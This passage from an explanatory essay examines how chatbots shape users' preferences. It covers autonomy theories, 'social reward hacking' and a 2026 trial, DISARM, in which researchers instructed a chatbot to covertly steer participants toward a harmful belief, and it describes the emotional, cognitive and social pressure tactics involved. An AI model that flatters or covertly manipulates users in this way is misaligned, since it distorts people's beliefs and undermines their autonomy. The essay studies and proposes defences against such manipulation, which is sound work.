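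In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes three conditions under which a person is autonomous in relation to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance. Third, the person's self-reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

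Suppose someone shows the man with the sister a winter's worth of his conversations and points out that the chatbot took his side in nearly all of them, and that its maker had trained it partly on thumbs-ups from people who enjoy agreement. If he would have objected to this at the time, his new idea of a good adviser fails the test. But someone who came to prefer blunt advice because gentle advice had repeatedly failed to help them might look at the same kind of record and approve of every step.

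Christman's test centers on the person's own view of the process, which should limit the risk of paternalism. Christman argues that for any process an outsider condemns, one can imagine a person who would autonomously want their choices formed that way. For instance, a writer might ask a chatbot to flatter them through a first draft, knowing exactly what the chatbot is doing and why.

The test has serious weaknesses, and *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993), a reply to Mele, acknowledges two of them. The test often depends on what a person would have done if they had reflected, and irrelevant accidents can affect the answer. People may also hate how they acquired something that they are right to value, as in Christman's example of someone who loves playing the piano but hated a crotchety old teacher's methods. Applying the test to chatbots is also difficult because, if long use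 has made someone less willing to question the chatbot, asking them to reflect on its influence relies on the ability that may have suffered. Christman's conditions exclude such a case in principle, but an observer would still have to recognise it.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, apply similar concerns to chatbots. They argue that a relationship with an AI system can alter both what a person wants and how the person perceives the system, so developers are trying to align it with preferences that change as people use it. They use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI, whether or not anyone intends it, uses social cues to shape people in ways that serve short-term goals, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of their long-term wellbeing. They also propose oversight that would help people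 recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse if they knew about them.

It remains hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. One sign of legitimate influence is that a chatbot persuades people with reasons they can examine. This sign has limits, because some of the most persuasive chatbots in the persuasion trials supplied many facts but got more of them wrong. Another sign is reversibility, because users who can easily try a different chatbot, or none, can reconsider. But some good changes, such as learning to read, are hard to reverse. Openness is easier to test, because researchers can tell people how a chatbot is trying to influence them and see whether the influence survives.

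### Showing people the manipulation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did this with 488 people in the United States. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer participants towards a harmful belief without revealing that aim.

About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags marked the replies that put emotional, cognitive or social pressure on them. If they clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve. A summary tracked the tactics over the whole conversation.

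Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants with the interface also rated the chatbot and its advice worse on all ten questions. For example, their average trust in its good intentions was 3.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.02 without the interface. The interface lowered the chatbot's rating for being ethical more than its rating for being capable, so people seem to have distrusted its motives more than its skill.

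Ibrahim and colleagues tested general warnings about flattery, which also lowered ratings but had no clear effect on what people believed. DISARM's labels may have worked better because they pointed to particular words and gave a motive. People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot that pushes a new belief than one that agrees with a belief they already hold.

At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked them to rate its advice again. This is close to a practical version of Christman's test, since people judged the advice after learning about the process behind it. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell more among people who had not used the interface. Yet people without the interface still rated the advice more favourably than those who had used it. Learning about manipulation afterwards may not fully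 undo its effects, so approval that remains after disclosure is weaker evidence than it seems. Another possible explanation is that DISARM's users had seen more of the chatbot's tactics in detail.

Companies could not easily add such an interface to existing products. DISARM could identify which tactic the chatbot was using because the researchers made the chatbot plan it before writing each reply. When two people labeled the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. A chatbot that manipulates people because of its training may have no explicit plan to read.

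All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial can't show how often labels would make people reject good advice. It covered one conversation and measured beliefs rather than people's idea of a good adviser. Smith and colleagues warn that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", making people feel safe talking to a chatbot they ought to leave. Around 40% of the messages from DISARM's users showed no resistance.

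### Writing the standard down

A company can also write down how its chatbot should behave and grade replies against that document. The main advantage is stability. If the document requires the chatbot to be honest about a weak business plan, that requirement still applies even if a year of flattery has changed what users want to hear.

By 2026 several companies were working at least partly this way. OpenAI has a document called the Model Spec and instructs its paid reviewers to mark down excessive flattery. Anthropic has copies of Claude grade replies against its written description of Claude's behaviour, which may help explain why Claude Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic about relationships than Opus 4.6.

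Users' ratings can still affect how a written standard is applied. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in 2025, it explained that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and then uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach its models how to apply them. A principle such as "be supportive" can be interpreted in many ways. If users' approval decides the interpretation, the principle may come to follow their tastes in practice, even though its wording stays the same.

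The usual objection to written standards is that they are paternalistic, because a company decides that it knows better than its users what is good for them. A company that tells its chatbot to disagree with users should answer by defending candour on its merits, rather than by claiming that users would want it if they thought clearly. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, casts doubt on such claims. Calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known defenders of nudges, take from people's own "purified" preferences. Hausman objects that behavioural economics has found no stable ranking of alternatives in people's minds, so it is unclear what there is to purify.

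How much a company interferes with its users depends on how it applies its standard. If it stops training on thumbs-ups, it doesn't override anyone's decision, because it has only stopped treating a rating as proof of quality. Users can still ask for encouragement, and OpenAI has said it wants to let them choose between several default personalities. Making candour the default goes a little further, but users can change it. Removing a model that people depend on, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, interferes much more and needs stronger evidence of harm. Relying entirely on ratings isn't neutral either, because the company chose the chatbot that helps shape those ratings.

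Kirk and colleagues propose a standard based on a theory that people have psychological needs for competence, autonomy and close relationships. This could make a written rule less dependent on a company's taste. For a chatbot, researchers could test whether people can still do a task without help, whether they make their own decisions, and whether they see their friends less. These outcomes are harder to inflate with flattery than a rating is. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare measures may help when people would be happy with either of two life-changing choices, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

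Some measures that follow from such a standard would be more intrusive than others. Kirk and colleagues mention deliberately making AI help less convenient so that people keep their own abilities. A student might welcome this, but someone with a tax deadline would reasonably resent it. The researchers are more careful about persuasion, saying that an AI system could use sound arguments to help people change their behaviour if they seek that help. This condition again gives weight to what people ask for in advance.

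Someone also has to write the standard. In 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, and would let more people test models before release. A broad panel would reduce the influence of the company's own preferences and its most vocal customers. But with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time, many panel members would have learned what to expect from a chatbot by using ChatGPT. OpenAI could record how long each member had used it, and compare the answers of long-standing users with those of people who had hardly used it.
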